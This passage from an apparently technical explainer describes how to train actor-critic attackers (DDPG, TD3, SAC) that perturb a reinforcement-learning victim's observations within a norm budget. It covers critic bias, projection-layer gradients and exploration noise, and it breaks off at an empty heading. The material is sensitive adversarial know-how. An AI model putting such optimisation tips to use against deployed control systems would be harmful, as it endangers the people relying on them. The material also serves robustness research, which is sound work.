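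A discount factor of 0.99 gives substantial weight to rewards 100 steps away, so three of the four attackers probably stopped training before their critics' estimates could include damage that far ahead. This matters little in MountainCar, because each step covers four frames and an episode stops after 200 frames, or 50 steps. On a task with longer episodes, an attacker with $\tau=0.001$ would need to train longer to benefit fully from planning ahead.

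### DDPG without target networks

Lillicrap and colleagues accepted the delay because they found stability mattered far more. To test this, they ran the same algorithm with a replay buffer and batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, but without target networks. The table shows some of their scores over five runs, scaled so that random actions score 0 and a planner with access to the physics model scores 1.

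| Task | Average with target networks | Average without | Best with target networks | Best without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 0.903 | −0.008 | 1.206 | 0.425 |
| Pendulum | 0.946 | 0.099 | 1.021 | 0.951 |
| Hopper | 0.676 | 0.078 | 0.936 | 0.917 |
| Walker2d | 0.705 | 0.393 | 1.573 | 1.397 |
| Reacher with a single joint | 0.981 | 1.010 | 1.102 | 1.083 |

Without target networks, DDPG's average result was lower on 26 of the 27 tasks, all except the single-joint reacher. On Pendulum and Hopper, however, its best result was almost as good, so DDPG could learn these tasks without target networks, but not reliably. Lillicrap and colleagues also report that a target network for only the actor or only the critic was not enough to train the critic consistently without divergence.

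Fujimoto and colleagues trained a critic on Hopper with $\tau$ set to 1, which amounts to having no target network, and to 0.1 and 0.01. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates fluctuated more at $\tau=1$ but settled at similar values in all three cases. When the actor also learned from the critic, the estimates diverged widely if the target network changed quickly. Since bootstrapping alone did little harm, the experiment suggests that the divergence comes from the actor continually changing to exploit the critic's errors.

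### Damage that does not occur

An actor trained to maximize the critic's estimates tends to choose actions that the critic overestimates. Suppose ten perturbations would each reduce the victim's score by 60 points, and the critic's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 63. If the attacker picks that perturbation, the critic overestimates the damage by about three points, and the inflated estimate then enters the target for the preceding state.

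DQN takes this maximum explicitly, whereas a deterministic actor only takes small steps that raise the critic's estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that these small steps are enough to cause overestimation. They compare the actor after a step along the critic's slope with the actor after an equally long step along the true slope. The first actor's estimated value is at least as high as the second's, but its true value is no higher. So if the critic does not underestimate the second actor on average, it does not underestimate the first either, and it overestimates the first whenever the two actors differ in value.

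They also measured the effect by comparing DDPG's estimates, averaged over 10,000 states, with the policy's actual returns. The estimates were clearly too high on Hopper and Walker2d. Lillicrap and colleagues had found no systematic bias on simple tasks such as Pendulum and CartPole, though the estimates were less accurate on harder tasks. Russo and Proutiere's attackers mostly faced simple tasks, so overestimation may have been mild there, but it should be worse for an attacker on Ant.

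An attacker can discover that the critic overestimates a perturbation's value by trying it, which adds the actual result to the replay buffer. But the critic's targets use the perturbations that the target actor chooses in the next state, and the attacker may never have tried those. Until it does, it may choose a perturbation that the critic wrongly rates as harmful over one that does real damage.

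### TD3's three corrections

Fujimoto and colleagues designed TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) to reduce these errors. It keeps DDPG's actor, replay buffer and target networks, but changes how the attacker computes the target and how often it updates the actor.

TD3 trains two critics, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target:

$$y=\bar r+\gamma\min_{i=1,2}Q_{w_i^-}(s',\bar s').$$

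Both critics train towards this target, and the actor follows the gradient of the first. A perturbation gets a high value in the target only if both critics give it a high value. Their errors are not independent, since they learn from the same replay buffer and targets, but they start from different random weights. Fujimoto and colleagues first tried a standard remedy from DQN, which chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. This helped little with an actor because the current and target networks were too similar.

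Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates tends to underestimate the value instead. If each critic's error has a standard deviation of 2 and the errors are independent, the smaller estimate is on average 1.1 too low. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much less harmful than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so does not spread their errors. An attacker may still miss a strong perturbation because its value is underestimated.

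Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates is right only when the critics estimate the attacker's return. In Russo and Proutiere's white-box Algorithm 2, the attacker trains a critic of the victim's return under attack and tries to minimize that return. Underestimates are the harmful error in this case, so the attacker should use the larger of the two estimates.

TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks only once every $d$ critic updates, with $d=2$ in the experiments. The delay gives the critics time to reduce their errors before the next actor update. Fujimoto and colleagues expect a longer delay to reduce errors further, but they allowed only one critic update per step, so a longer delay would have left the actor with too little training. With their settings of $\tau=0.005$ and $d=2$, the contribution of a target network's old parameters falls by half after about 277 critic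 updates.

A deterministic actor can also settle on a narrow spike in the critic that is pure fitting error. TD3 therefore adds random noise to the target action, so that the target reflects the average value of a small neighbourhood. For an attacker, the false state in the target becomes

$$\bar s'=s'+\Pi\big(\chi_{\phi^-}(s')-s'+\eta\big),\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),-c,c\big),$$

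where $\Pi$ is the projection onto the norm ball. Without the projection, the noise could carry the perturbation beyond the budget. The attacker can never try such a perturbation, so no data would correct the critic's estimate for it.

The noise must also be scaled to the budget. Fujimoto and colleagues used $\sigma=0.2$ and $c=0.5$ for ordinary control, which become $0.2\,\varepsilon$ and $0.5\,\varepsilon$ for an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. If the target actor has pushed every component to its limit, the projection removes all outward noise, and the average perturbation is about 8 per cent weaker than the one the actor chose. If harm is linear in the perturbation, this makes the target slightly too low. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker should also divide the noise by $\sqrt n$, as with the spread of a Gaussian policy.

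TD3 averages the critic's target over a neighbourhood by adding noise to the next perturbation, but not to the current one. When the victim has discrete actions, a small change in the current perturbation can suddenly switch the victim's action, so the critic must still fit a jump in the immediate effect.

Fujimoto and colleagues removed the corrections one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps each.

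| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the smaller-of-two target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without the target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| None of the three (DDPG with TD3's settings) | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Original DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |

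The second critic matters most, especially on Ant, where removing it cuts the return by four fifths. The delay and the noise clearly help only on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, most of the improvement over the original DDPG came from changes to the network design, settings and exploration rather than from these three corrections. Adding only the second critic to the retuned DDPG lowered the return on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470.

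These results come from ordinary control. They give anyone building on Russo and Proutiere's algorithm, which has no second critic, good reason to add one. But they do not show how much a second critic would help an attacker, whose action has many more components.

### How soft actor-critic differs

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, also learns from a replay buffer and usually trains two critics, but its actor is a Gaussian policy like PPO's, with a tanh function that keeps each draw within bounds. Besides its reward, SAC earns a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random its choice is. The target becomes

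$$y=\bar r+\gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2}Q_{w_i^-}(s',\bar s')-\alpha\log\chi_\phi(\bar s'|s')\Big],$$

where the attacker draws $\bar s'$ from its current policy, so SAC needs no target actor. The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The random draw also takes the place of TD3's target noise.

SAC avoids most of the noise in PPO's gradient. It computes each Gaussian sample as a fixed function of the mean, the standard deviation and a random number, then backpropagates the critic's gradient through that function. If the critic is linear in the Gaussian sample, the gradient with respect to the mean is the same for every random number.

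TD3 and SAC also explore differently. TD3 adds noise of a size the programmer sets, whereas SAC learns how much to randomise each action component in each state. Most versions of SAC adjust $\alpha$ automatically to hold the entropy near a chosen level. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found this consistently better than a fixed $\alpha$ when training humanoid robots. They got the best results with a target entropy of zero for walking and $-n/2$ for imitating recorded human movements, where $n$ is the number of action components. If each component ranges from −1 to 1, an entropy of $-n/2$ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15 per component.

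Such a target makes sense only if the attacker measures its perturbation in units of the budget. On the raw scale with $\varepsilon=0.05$, even a uniformly random perturbation would have an entropy of only $-2.3\,n$. The target of $-n/2$ would be out of reach, so $\alpha$ would keep rising until the entropy bonus outweighed the damage to the victim. Even with the right scale, the bonus discourages the attacker from settling at a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ cube, where the most harmful perturbation often lies. After training, the attacker can use the mean instead of sampling.

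### Actors stuck on a local peak

A perfect critic would not guarantee a strong attack, because the actor only climbs from where it is. Suppose that shifting one sensor reading down costs the victim 40 points, shifting it up costs 70, and leaving it alone costs nothing. An actor that starts with a slight downward shift will move further down and stay there. The loss in a state is the gap

$$\Delta(s)=\max_{\bar s\in B(s)}Q^\chi(s,\bar s)-Q^\chi(s,\chi(s)),$$

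which is 30 in this case.

In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) define this gap for deterministic actors in general. They plotted the learned Q-values of a pendulum task in which some ranges of action are invalid, and found that TD3's actor had converged to one of the lower peaks of its final critic. TD3 did poorly on a similarly restricted HalfCheetah in the comparison by Korkmaz and colleagues. Jain and colleagues point out that larger networks do not solve the problem. Extra weights often help a network escape poor solutions during training, but these peaks are in the action space, and the task determines their shape.

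Jain and colleagues address this by training several actors. The first is trained by gradient ascent on the critic, as usual. The next is trained on a modified critic in which every value below that of the first actor's action is raised to that level, which flattens the lower peaks. The agent then takes the proposed action with the highest Q-value. They prove that the number of local peaks never increases from one modified critic to the next. However, the flattened regions provide no gradient, so in practice they train a smoother approximation, to which the proof does not apply. They report better results than with randomly sampled proposals or an ensemble of ordinary actors on restricted locomotion, dexterous manipulation and recommendation tasks.

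The attacker's difficulty should depend on the victim. Under a small budget, a victim with continuous actions responds almost linearly, and a linear function on a norm ball has no local maximum below the global one. A victim with discrete actions is harder because each action creates its own plateau. The recommendation tasks have a similar structure, since the agent chooses a continuous vector and the system replaces it with the nearest real item.

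Using several actors would help an attacker only if its critic is accurate, because choosing the action with the highest estimated value again favours actions that the critic overrates. Jain and colleagues note that a stochastic actor, such as the one in SAC, can also settle on a poor distribution, just as a deterministic actor can settle on a poor action.

### Recent alternatives to slow target networks

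Target networks remain the standard choice in this kind of learning, according to Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm *CARE-VI* (September 2026) still uses soft updates and changes only how the learner values the next state. Pleiss and colleagues also keep the target network, but try to avoid training on its outdated estimates. They draw more steps from the replay buffer than they need and discard those where the target network's estimates differ most from the current critic's.

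For example, suppose the current estimate for a perturbation is 58 and the slow copy gives a target of 60.4. If the current critic would give a target of 62, both targets would raise the estimate, so the step gets the full score of 1. If it would give 57, the targets would move the estimate in opposite directions, and the score is 0.23. On ten Atari games, this selection raised the median peak score by 38 per cent and added less than 4 per cent to the running time. Pleiss and colleagues also report improvements in continuous control, but describe their reasoning as a heuristic without a guarantee.

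*Chunking the Critic* (2025) replaces soft updates with a snapshot of the critic that stays frozen for 20 updates. The paper describes this as training without a target network, but the snapshot functions as a hard-updated target network. Performance matched or exceeded that of soft updates on locomotion and sparse-reward tasks. On Walker2d, freezing the snapshot for up to 10,000 updates reduced performance only slightly. The interval may matter less than the common use of small $\tau$ values suggests.

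Other methods remove the target network entirely. CrossQ, an actor-critic method, uses a form of batch normalisation and bounded activations to keep the critic stable. Korkmaz and colleagues tried a similar change in Q3C, their method without an actor. On Walker2d, the modified version learned faster at first but reached about the same final performance as the original. They call the result preliminary, and it covers only one task.

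*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data without a target network or a second critic. It treats the two as fixes for different problems. A target network keeps the critic's training targets from shifting with each change in its own output, while a second critic counters the upward bias from choosing the highest estimate. An attacker that drops one therefore cannot rely on the other to replace it.

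The best way to use the second critic also depends on the rest of the design. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained TD3 on many simulated robots in parallel, with batches of 32,768 steps and a critic that predicts a distribution of returns instead of only the mean. It solved a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on one graphics card, whereas earlier algorithms had failed on many tasks from the same benchmark after 48 hours. Taking the smaller of the two critics' estimates generally worked better than averaging them. In later humanoid experiments, the same group added layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each layer, and averaging worked better.

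In the FastTD3 experiments, Seo and colleagues found that a version of SAC trained unstably, and they suspected that maximising entropy is difficult when actions have many components. Their later version, with layer normalisation, averaged critics and a much smaller initial entropy bonus, was stable and slightly outperformed FastTD3 in several walking tests. The number of components therefore did not make instability unavoidable, at least for humanoid robots, whose actions have far fewer components than those of an attacker on Ant.

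An attacker could copy this approach if it can run many simulations of the victim at once, which is realistic for developers testing their own system but not for an outsider with access to a single robot. The group's later experiments on simple walking tasks worked better with a discount factor of 0.97 than with 0.99. The lower factor reduces the accumulated effect of a constant error from 100 times its size to about 33 times, but it would suit attackers less well because it gives less weight to delayed damage.

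## Keeping perturbations inside the norm ball while exploring it

An actor network outputs $n$ numbers, and the critic's gradient does not keep them within the attacker's budget. Russo and Proutiere enforce the budget with a fixed last layer that moves any output outside the norm ball to the nearest point of the ball. This keeps every perturbation within the budget, including the random ones the attacker tries during training. However, the layer changes the gradient that reaches the actor and the effect of the exploration noise.

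### The projection layer

For an $\ell_2$ budget, the nearest point of the ball lies on the straight line from the output $x$ to the centre, so the projection only has to shorten $x$:

$$\Pi_2(x)=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|x\|}\Big)\,x.$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each component separately:

$$\Pi_\infty(x)_i=\max\big(-\varepsilon,\min(\varepsilon,x_i)\big).$$

For $x=(0.06,\,0.08)$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the length of $x$ is 0.1, twice $\varepsilon$, so the $\ell_2$ projection halves it to $(0.03,\,0.04)$. Clipping each coordinate to $[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]$ gives $(0.05,\,0.05)$, which points in a different direction from $x$.

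In Russo and Proutiere's training procedure, the layer acts on the actor's output $x$ plus the exploration noise $e$, and the attacker adds the true state last:

$$\bar s=s+\Pi_2\big(x+e\big).$$

The noise is added before the projection because adding it afterwards could push the perturbation out of the ball. The projection layer would shrink the whole observation towards zero if its input included the state, so the state is added afterwards. A constant of $10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero.

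The layer limits only the distance between the true and the false state. Formally, $\bar s$ must also be a possible state, but the projection doesn't ensure this. In MountainCar the position runs from −1.2 to 0.6, so when the car is at the left-hand wall, the attacker could report a position beyond it. The victim's network would accept that reading, but a simple range check would expose the attack.

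The actor's tanh units can output values between −1 and 1, a far wider range than the budget allows. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the ball covers 0.2 per cent of the possible outputs in MountainCar and less than a trillionth in LunarLander, where outputs have eight components. The projection therefore shortens nearly all outputs unless they stay very close to zero, so the actor in effect controls only their direction.

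### What the projection does to the gradient

In the actor's update, the critic's slopes pass backwards through the projection before they reach the actor's weights. Inside the ball the projection changes nothing, so the slopes pass through intact. Outside the $\ell_2$ ball, the output of the layer is $\varepsilon x/\|x\|$, and the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{\varepsilon x_i}{\|x\|}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\|x\|}\Big(I_{ij}-\frac{x_ix_j}{\|x\|^2}\Big),$$

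where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $u=x/\|x\|$ for the direction of the output, the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) is

$$J=\frac{\varepsilon}{\|x\|}\big(I-uu^\top\big).$$

The factor $I-uu^\top$ removes the part of the gradient that points along $u$, because making $x$ longer or shorter has no effect while it remains outside the ball. The factor $\varepsilon/\|x\|$ shrinks what is left. In the example, $u=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\varepsilon/\|x\|=0.5$, so

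$$J=0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.32&-0.24\\-0.24&0.18\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the critic's gradient at the projected point is $g=(3,\,5)$. The actor receives $Jg=(-0.24,\,0.18)$, which has a length of only 0.3, compared with 5.8 for $g$. The attacker loses little here because the current perturbation, $(0.03,\,0.04)$, is already close to the best one in the ball, which is $\varepsilon g/\|g\|=(0.026,\,0.043)$ if harm is linear with gradient $g$. The remaining gradient turns the perturbation toward that optimum.

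The missing part of the gradient matters when the best perturbation lies inside the ball. If a victim errs only when a reading shifts by 0.02 to 0.03, the actor would have to shorten its perturbation, but it receives no gradient in that direction while its raw output is outside the ball.

The shrinking factor slows learning even when the best perturbation is on the boundary. An output of length 1 has to move ten times as far as one of length 0.1 to turn through the same angle, and its gradient is ten times smaller, so plain gradient ascent turns it a hundred times more slowly. Russo and Proutiere used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This mostly compensates for the smaller gradient, but the output still has to move ten times as far.

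The outputs also tend to grow during training. Since the gradient is at right angles to $x$, a step $d$ along it increases the squared length by $\|d\|^2$. This holds only roughly, because the same weights produce the outputs for many states. The growth eventually stops when the tanh units saturate, but saturation makes the gradient even smaller. Multiplying the tanh outputs by $\varepsilon$ before the projection would avoid much of this. A typical LunarLander output would then be about 1.6 times the ball's radius instead of about 33 times.

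Clipping under an $\ell_\infty$ budget does more damage, because a clipped component receives no gradient. Suppose the critic's slopes are $(3,\,-5)$ and the actor outputs $(0.06,\,0.08)$. The clipped perturbation $(0.05,\,0.05)$ lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1, while $(0.05,\,-0.05)$ would raise it by 0.4. Both components are clipped, so the actor gets no signal to reverse the second one. The critic may learn from exploration noise that a negative second component is better, but the actor's update uses the noise-free output, where the clip multiplies the critic's slope by zero. Only updates from other states, which share the same weights, can bring the second component back within the budget. With the $\ell_2$ projection and the same slopes, the actor would receive the gradient $(2.16,\,-1.62)$ and change direction quickly.

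The $\ell_2$ projection removes one of the $n$ directions in which an $n$-component perturbation can vary, so the share it removes shrinks as $n$ grows. Clipping to an $\ell_\infty$ budget can remove all $n$ directions, which happens at a corner of the cube, where the most harmful perturbation often lies.

### Remedies from action-constrained learning

Robot controllers face a similar difficulty when a motor's torque or a machine's total power is limited. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, named it the zero-gradient problem and measured it in a task that allocates 150 bicycles among five stations with room for 35 each. The gradients were never zero after the projection layer, but most were close to zero before it, and the learner that relied on them made almost no progress. The set of allowed allocations has flat sides and corners, as a cube does, so many different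 outputs share the same nearest allowed point.

Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection by using the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for optimisation under constraints. For each state, the learner finds the point $c$ of the allowed set that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's gradient $g$. It then moves from the projected action a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards $c$,

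$$\tilde a=\Pi(x)+\beta\,\big(c-\Pi(x)\big),$$

and trains the actor to output $\tilde a$, as in ordinary regression. For general constraints, finding $c$ requires an optimisation program. On a norm ball it takes one line: $c=\varepsilon g/\|g\|$ for $\ell_2$ and $c=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for $\ell_\infty$. The second formula is the fast gradient sign method applied to the attacker's own critic. In the example where both components were stuck, $c=(0.05,\,-0.05)$, and a step with $\beta=0.05$ sets the actor the goal of $(0.05,\,0.045)$. The second component starts to move back.

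In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, a two-joint arm had to reach a target while keeping its two torques inside an $\ell_2$ ball, $a_1^2+a_2^2\le0.05$. They compared three learners built on DDPG. The Frank–Wolfe learner averaged −4.76, compared with −7.25 for one that backpropagated through the projection and −11.15 for one whose actor didn't account for the projection.

In a later, broader comparison, the Frank–Wolfe learner barely outperformed one that passed its gradient through the projection on this task. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, tested 13 methods with ten runs each, using the same ball in a different simulation of the arm. The table gives mean rewards and standard errors for the versions based on TD3. The last column shows results for HalfCheetah with a limit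 on the joints' total power, trained with small batches because the general-purpose projection layer was too slow for larger ones.

| How the learner treats the constraint | Arm, $\ell_2$ ball | HalfCheetah, power limit |
|---|---|---|
| Critic learns from projected actions, actor ignores the projection | −4.65 ± 0.59 | 4,108 ± 399 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the set | 9.90 ± 2.69 | 5,303 ± 115 |
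| Critic and actor both use raw outputs | 17.81 ± 0.33 | 5,826 ± 366 |
| The same, with a penalty | 19.70 ± 0.30 | 6,787 ± 378 |
| Gradient passes through the projection | 19.12 ± 0.30 | 7,053 ± 239 |
| The same, with a penalty | 19.15 ± 0.51 | 7,306 ± 362 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 19.70 ± 0.33 | 5,984 ± 319 |
| Shorten towards the centre until inside | 18.46 ± 0.86 | 7,245 ± 191 |
| Smooth radial squashing | 18.76 ± 0.37 | 7,387 ± 204 |

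The first row contains the only serious mistake. It trains the critic only on projected actions but updates the actor using the critic's gradient at the raw output, where the critic has no data. An attacker would repeat the mistake by storing the projected $\bar s$ and then differentiating the critic at the unprojected $\bar s$. Russo and Proutiere's algorithm avoids this because its actor includes the projection, so it belongs in the fifth row. On a ball centred at zero, shortening towards the centre is the same as nearest-point projection, so the difference of 0.66 on the arm between the rows for these two methods comes from chance or other implementation details.

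The methods in the third and fourth rows treat the projection as part of the environment, as the attack MDP treats the victim. The replay buffer stores the raw output, and the critic learns the value of acting on its projection. This is the simplest method to add to an existing program, and Kasaura and colleagues recommend its SAC version as a first choice. Outside the ball, moving a raw output straight outwards does not change its true value, so the gradient can still vanish. The penalty fixes this. For a ball, it equals $\|x\|-\varepsilon$ outside and zero inside, so its gradient outside is $u$, the direction that the projection removes. The penalty therefore pulls outside points inwards, which also keeps the factor $\varepsilon/\|x\|$ from becoming small.

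Radial squashing replaces the hard boundary with a smooth one. On a ball it shortens $x$ to the length $\varepsilon\tanh(\|x\|/\varepsilon)$. For $x=(0.06,\,0.08)$ this gives $(0.029,\,0.039)$ and preserves 7 per cent of the gradient along $u$, whereas the nearest-point projection preserves none. The mapping is also invertible, which SAC needs to compute the probability of its perturbations. The projection sends whole regions to single points, so those probabilities are no longer ordinary densities. But SAC scored 15.69 on the arm with radial squashing, against 18.84 with raw outputs, and Kasaura and colleagues could not explain why.

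These comparisons suggest that the vanishing gradient is a minor problem for an $\ell_2$ attacker, at least with two components, provided the actor and critic evaluate the same thing. But neither study tested an attack on a trained agent, and a radius of 0.22 is more than four times Russo and Proutiere's budget.

### Smooth bounds for the cube

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the usual alternative to clipping is a scaled tanh, $\delta_i=\varepsilon\tanh(x_i)$. Its slope, $\varepsilon(1-\tanh^2 x_i)$, never reaches zero but shrinks near the bounds, to 1 per cent of its maximum at $x_i=3$ and 0.02 per cent at $x_i=5$. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) applies tanh to its Gaussian samples and subtracts the logarithm of the slope in each dimension from their log-probability.

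The raw outputs of trained policies often fall in the flat part of the tanh. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) sampled those of a trained SAC policy and found that 46.4 per cent fell where the slope was below 0.05. For an attacker, this would mean that nearly half of the perturbation's components used more than 97 per cent of their budget. The attacker may need large perturbations, but reversing one would be slow.

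*Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) instead uses $x_i/\sqrt{1+x_i^2}$, in a method that limits how fast each joint of a robot may move. The slope of this function falls in proportion to $1/|x_i|^3$, much more slowly than the exponential decline of the tanh's slope. At $x_i=5$ it is still 0.75 per cent of the maximum. But the function also approaches its bound more slowly, so an actor needs larger outputs to use the same share of the budget. At 99 per cent of the budget, its slope is 0.3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 2 per cent for the tanh. The slower decline is therefore no clear advantage for an attacker whose best perturbation is at a corner.

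Liao and colleagues also add a penalty on $\|x\|^2$, which keeps the outputs out of the flat region under either function. Their method had a higher mean return than a tanh version in all eight comparisons, but with five runs each, the spreads overlapped in seven.

*Inverted gradients* replace the squashing function with a change to the gradient. The learner multiplies the critic's gradient for each component $x_i$ by $(\varepsilon-x_i)/2\varepsilon$ if the gradient would increase the component, and by $(x_i+\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$ if it would decrease it. At $x_i=0.04$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the factor is 0.1 for an increase and 0.9 for a decrease. At $x_i=0.06$, the factor for an increase is −0.1, so the gradient reverses and brings the component back toward the bound. A component can therefore settle near the bound and still move away later.

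*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2015) compared inverted gradients with squashing functions and with zeroing the gradient at the bounds, on a simulated soccer task. Only agents trained with inverted gradients learned reliably. The four agents trained with the other two methods could not consistently reach the ball or score. However, so few runs on one task are weak evidence against tanh squashing, which works well in SAC and TD3. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) chose inverted gradients for a robot's joint angles because saturated tanh units need many updates to recover. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (2016) alters the gradient only after an action violates the bounds.

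Inverted gradients need a separate bound for each component, so they suit the $\ell_\infty$ cube. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the bound on each component depends on all the others.

### Comparing budgets and scaling observations

The shape of the ball determines how much harm a given $\varepsilon$ allows and how the gradient behaves at the boundary. If harm is linear in the perturbation, with slopes $g$, the most harmful $\ell_2$ perturbation does $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ of harm, and the most harmful $\ell_\infty$ perturbation does $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. The ratio of the second to the first ranges from 1, when only one component matters, to $\sqrt n$, when all $n$ components matter equally. On Ant, an $\ell_\infty$ budget therefore allows up to 10.5 times as much harm as an $\ell_2$ budget with the same $\varepsilon$.

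Huang and colleagues use the larger radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, at which the $\ell_2$ ball contains the whole cube and touches its corners. An optimal $\ell_2$ attacker therefore does at least as much harm as an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, and $\sqrt n$ times as much when only one component matters. No single conversion makes the two budgets equivalent for every victim.

The $\ell_\infty$ cube and the $\ell_2$ ball differ far more in volume than in the harm that attacks within them cause. Liao and colleagues' formula for the box-to-ball volume ratio implies that, at equal $\varepsilon$, the cube has 1.3 times the volume of the ball with two components, 63 times with eight and about 930,000 times with 17. With eight or more components, an attacker that uses the $\ell_2$ projection when the rules allow the whole cube therefore excludes nearly all of the allowed perturbations.

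Both budgets also treat a change of 0.05 as about equally large in every component. In MountainCar's original units, the position covers a range of 1.8 and the velocity a range of only 0.14, so a shift of 0.05 is 3 per cent of the position range but 36 per cent of the velocity range. An attacker could distort the reported velocity heavily while barely changing the reported position. Rescaling each component to a common range before the projection removes this imbalance. Rescaling afterwards would not help, because the projection would already have applied the budget in the original units.

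### Changing the budget after training

Russo and Proutiere trained each DDPG attacker only at $\varepsilon=0.05$. To test other budgets, they kept the trained weights and changed the radius of the projection layer. The raw output $(0.06,\,0.08)$ becomes $(0.012,\,0.016)$ at $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $(0.042,\,0.056)$ at $\varepsilon=0.07$. As long as the raw output is longer than the new radius, the projection keeps its direction and scales it to the full budget. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, this output would pass through unchanged and use only half the budget.

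Keeping the same perturbation direction when the budget changes is right if harm is linear in the perturbation and the value of later states does not depend on the budget. In general, a larger budget also strengthens every later perturbation, which may change the best state to steer the victim towards and therefore the best direction now. Russo and Proutiere report that the attack seems to generalise well to other budgets. They did not train attackers at those budgets for comparison, so retrained attackers might do more damage than they measured.

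Another approach makes the size of the perturbation an input to the critic. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) write an attack on observations as $\eta A$, where $A$ is a direction of length 1 and $\eta$ is a magnitude. A gradient attack supplies the direction, and a critic estimates the victim's return for each of 40 magnitudes, each three quarters of the previous one. Training covers magnitudes across the whole permitted range, so the critic does not have to extrapolate from a single budget.

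Schott and colleagues use the critic to limit the attack so that the victim can still earn a chosen share of its return. On HalfCheetah with a fixed victim, lowering that share led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. To train one policy for many budgets, an attacker could similarly give $\varepsilon$ to both its networks as an input and vary it during training.

### Random directions on the boundary

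A deterministic actor explores only through the noise the attacker adds to its output. On MountainCar, Russo and Proutiere initially drew each noise component uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, and narrowed the range to ±0.001 over 28,000 of the 40,000 training steps. The initial range was the same on LunarLander, but ±0.3 on CartPole and ±2 on continuous MountainCar.

With two components, this noise has a typical length of 0.41, about eight times the budget $\varepsilon$, and the noise alone falls inside the ball in only 0.8 per cent of draws. For example, adding the noise $(0.3,\,-0.2)$ to the output $(0.06,\,0.08)$ gives $(0.36,\,-0.12)$, which the projection shortens to $(0.047,\,-0.016)$. The result points 72 degrees away from the direction the actor chose. Early in training, the attacker therefore tries mostly random directions at full strength and almost never a smaller perturbation.

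When the raw output lies outside the ball, its length affects only how far the noise turns the perturbation. If the actor produced $(0.6,\,0.8)$ instead, the noise-free perturbation would still be $(0.03,\,0.04)$, but the same noise would turn it by only 19 degrees. As the outputs grow during training, exploration narrows faster than the noise schedule suggests. At the final setting of ±0.001, the noise turns a two-component output of length 1 by less than a tenth of a degree.

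*Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) describes a related problem with adding exploration noise before a tanh. If the raw output is 3, noise of ±0.5 moves the result only between 98.7 and 99.8 per cent of the bound, so the learner hardly explores. Russo and Proutiere add their noise after the tanh, so saturation doesn't suppress it.

Random directions become less useful as the number of components grows. Let $w$ be the direction that harms the victim most and $v$ a random direction, both of length 1. The squares of the $n$ components of $v$ add up to 1, and each has the same average, so the squared alignment $(v\cdot w)^2$ averages $1/n$. The alignment therefore typically has size $1/\sqrt n$, and $v$ is as likely to help the victim as to harm it. If harm is linear in the perturbation, the alignment is the fraction of the maximum harm that a perturbation along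 $v$ achieves.

| Victim's task | Components | Typical alignment | Random directions that achieve at least half the maximum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CartPole | 4 | 0.50 | 20% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.35 | 9% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.24 | 1.7% |
| Ant | 111 | 0.09 | about 1 in 100 million |

A critic can still learn from weakly aligned perturbations. When harm is linear, it can learn all $n$ slopes from random directions, even if none of them does much damage. Learning is harder when the victim chooses among discrete actions, because a weak perturbation may not change the victim's choice, and the critic then learns nothing from it. Random perturbations also leave the victim close to its usual trajectory. If the attacker never gets the car stuck in the valley, it collects no data on how to keep it there.

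### Noise guided by the victim's gradients

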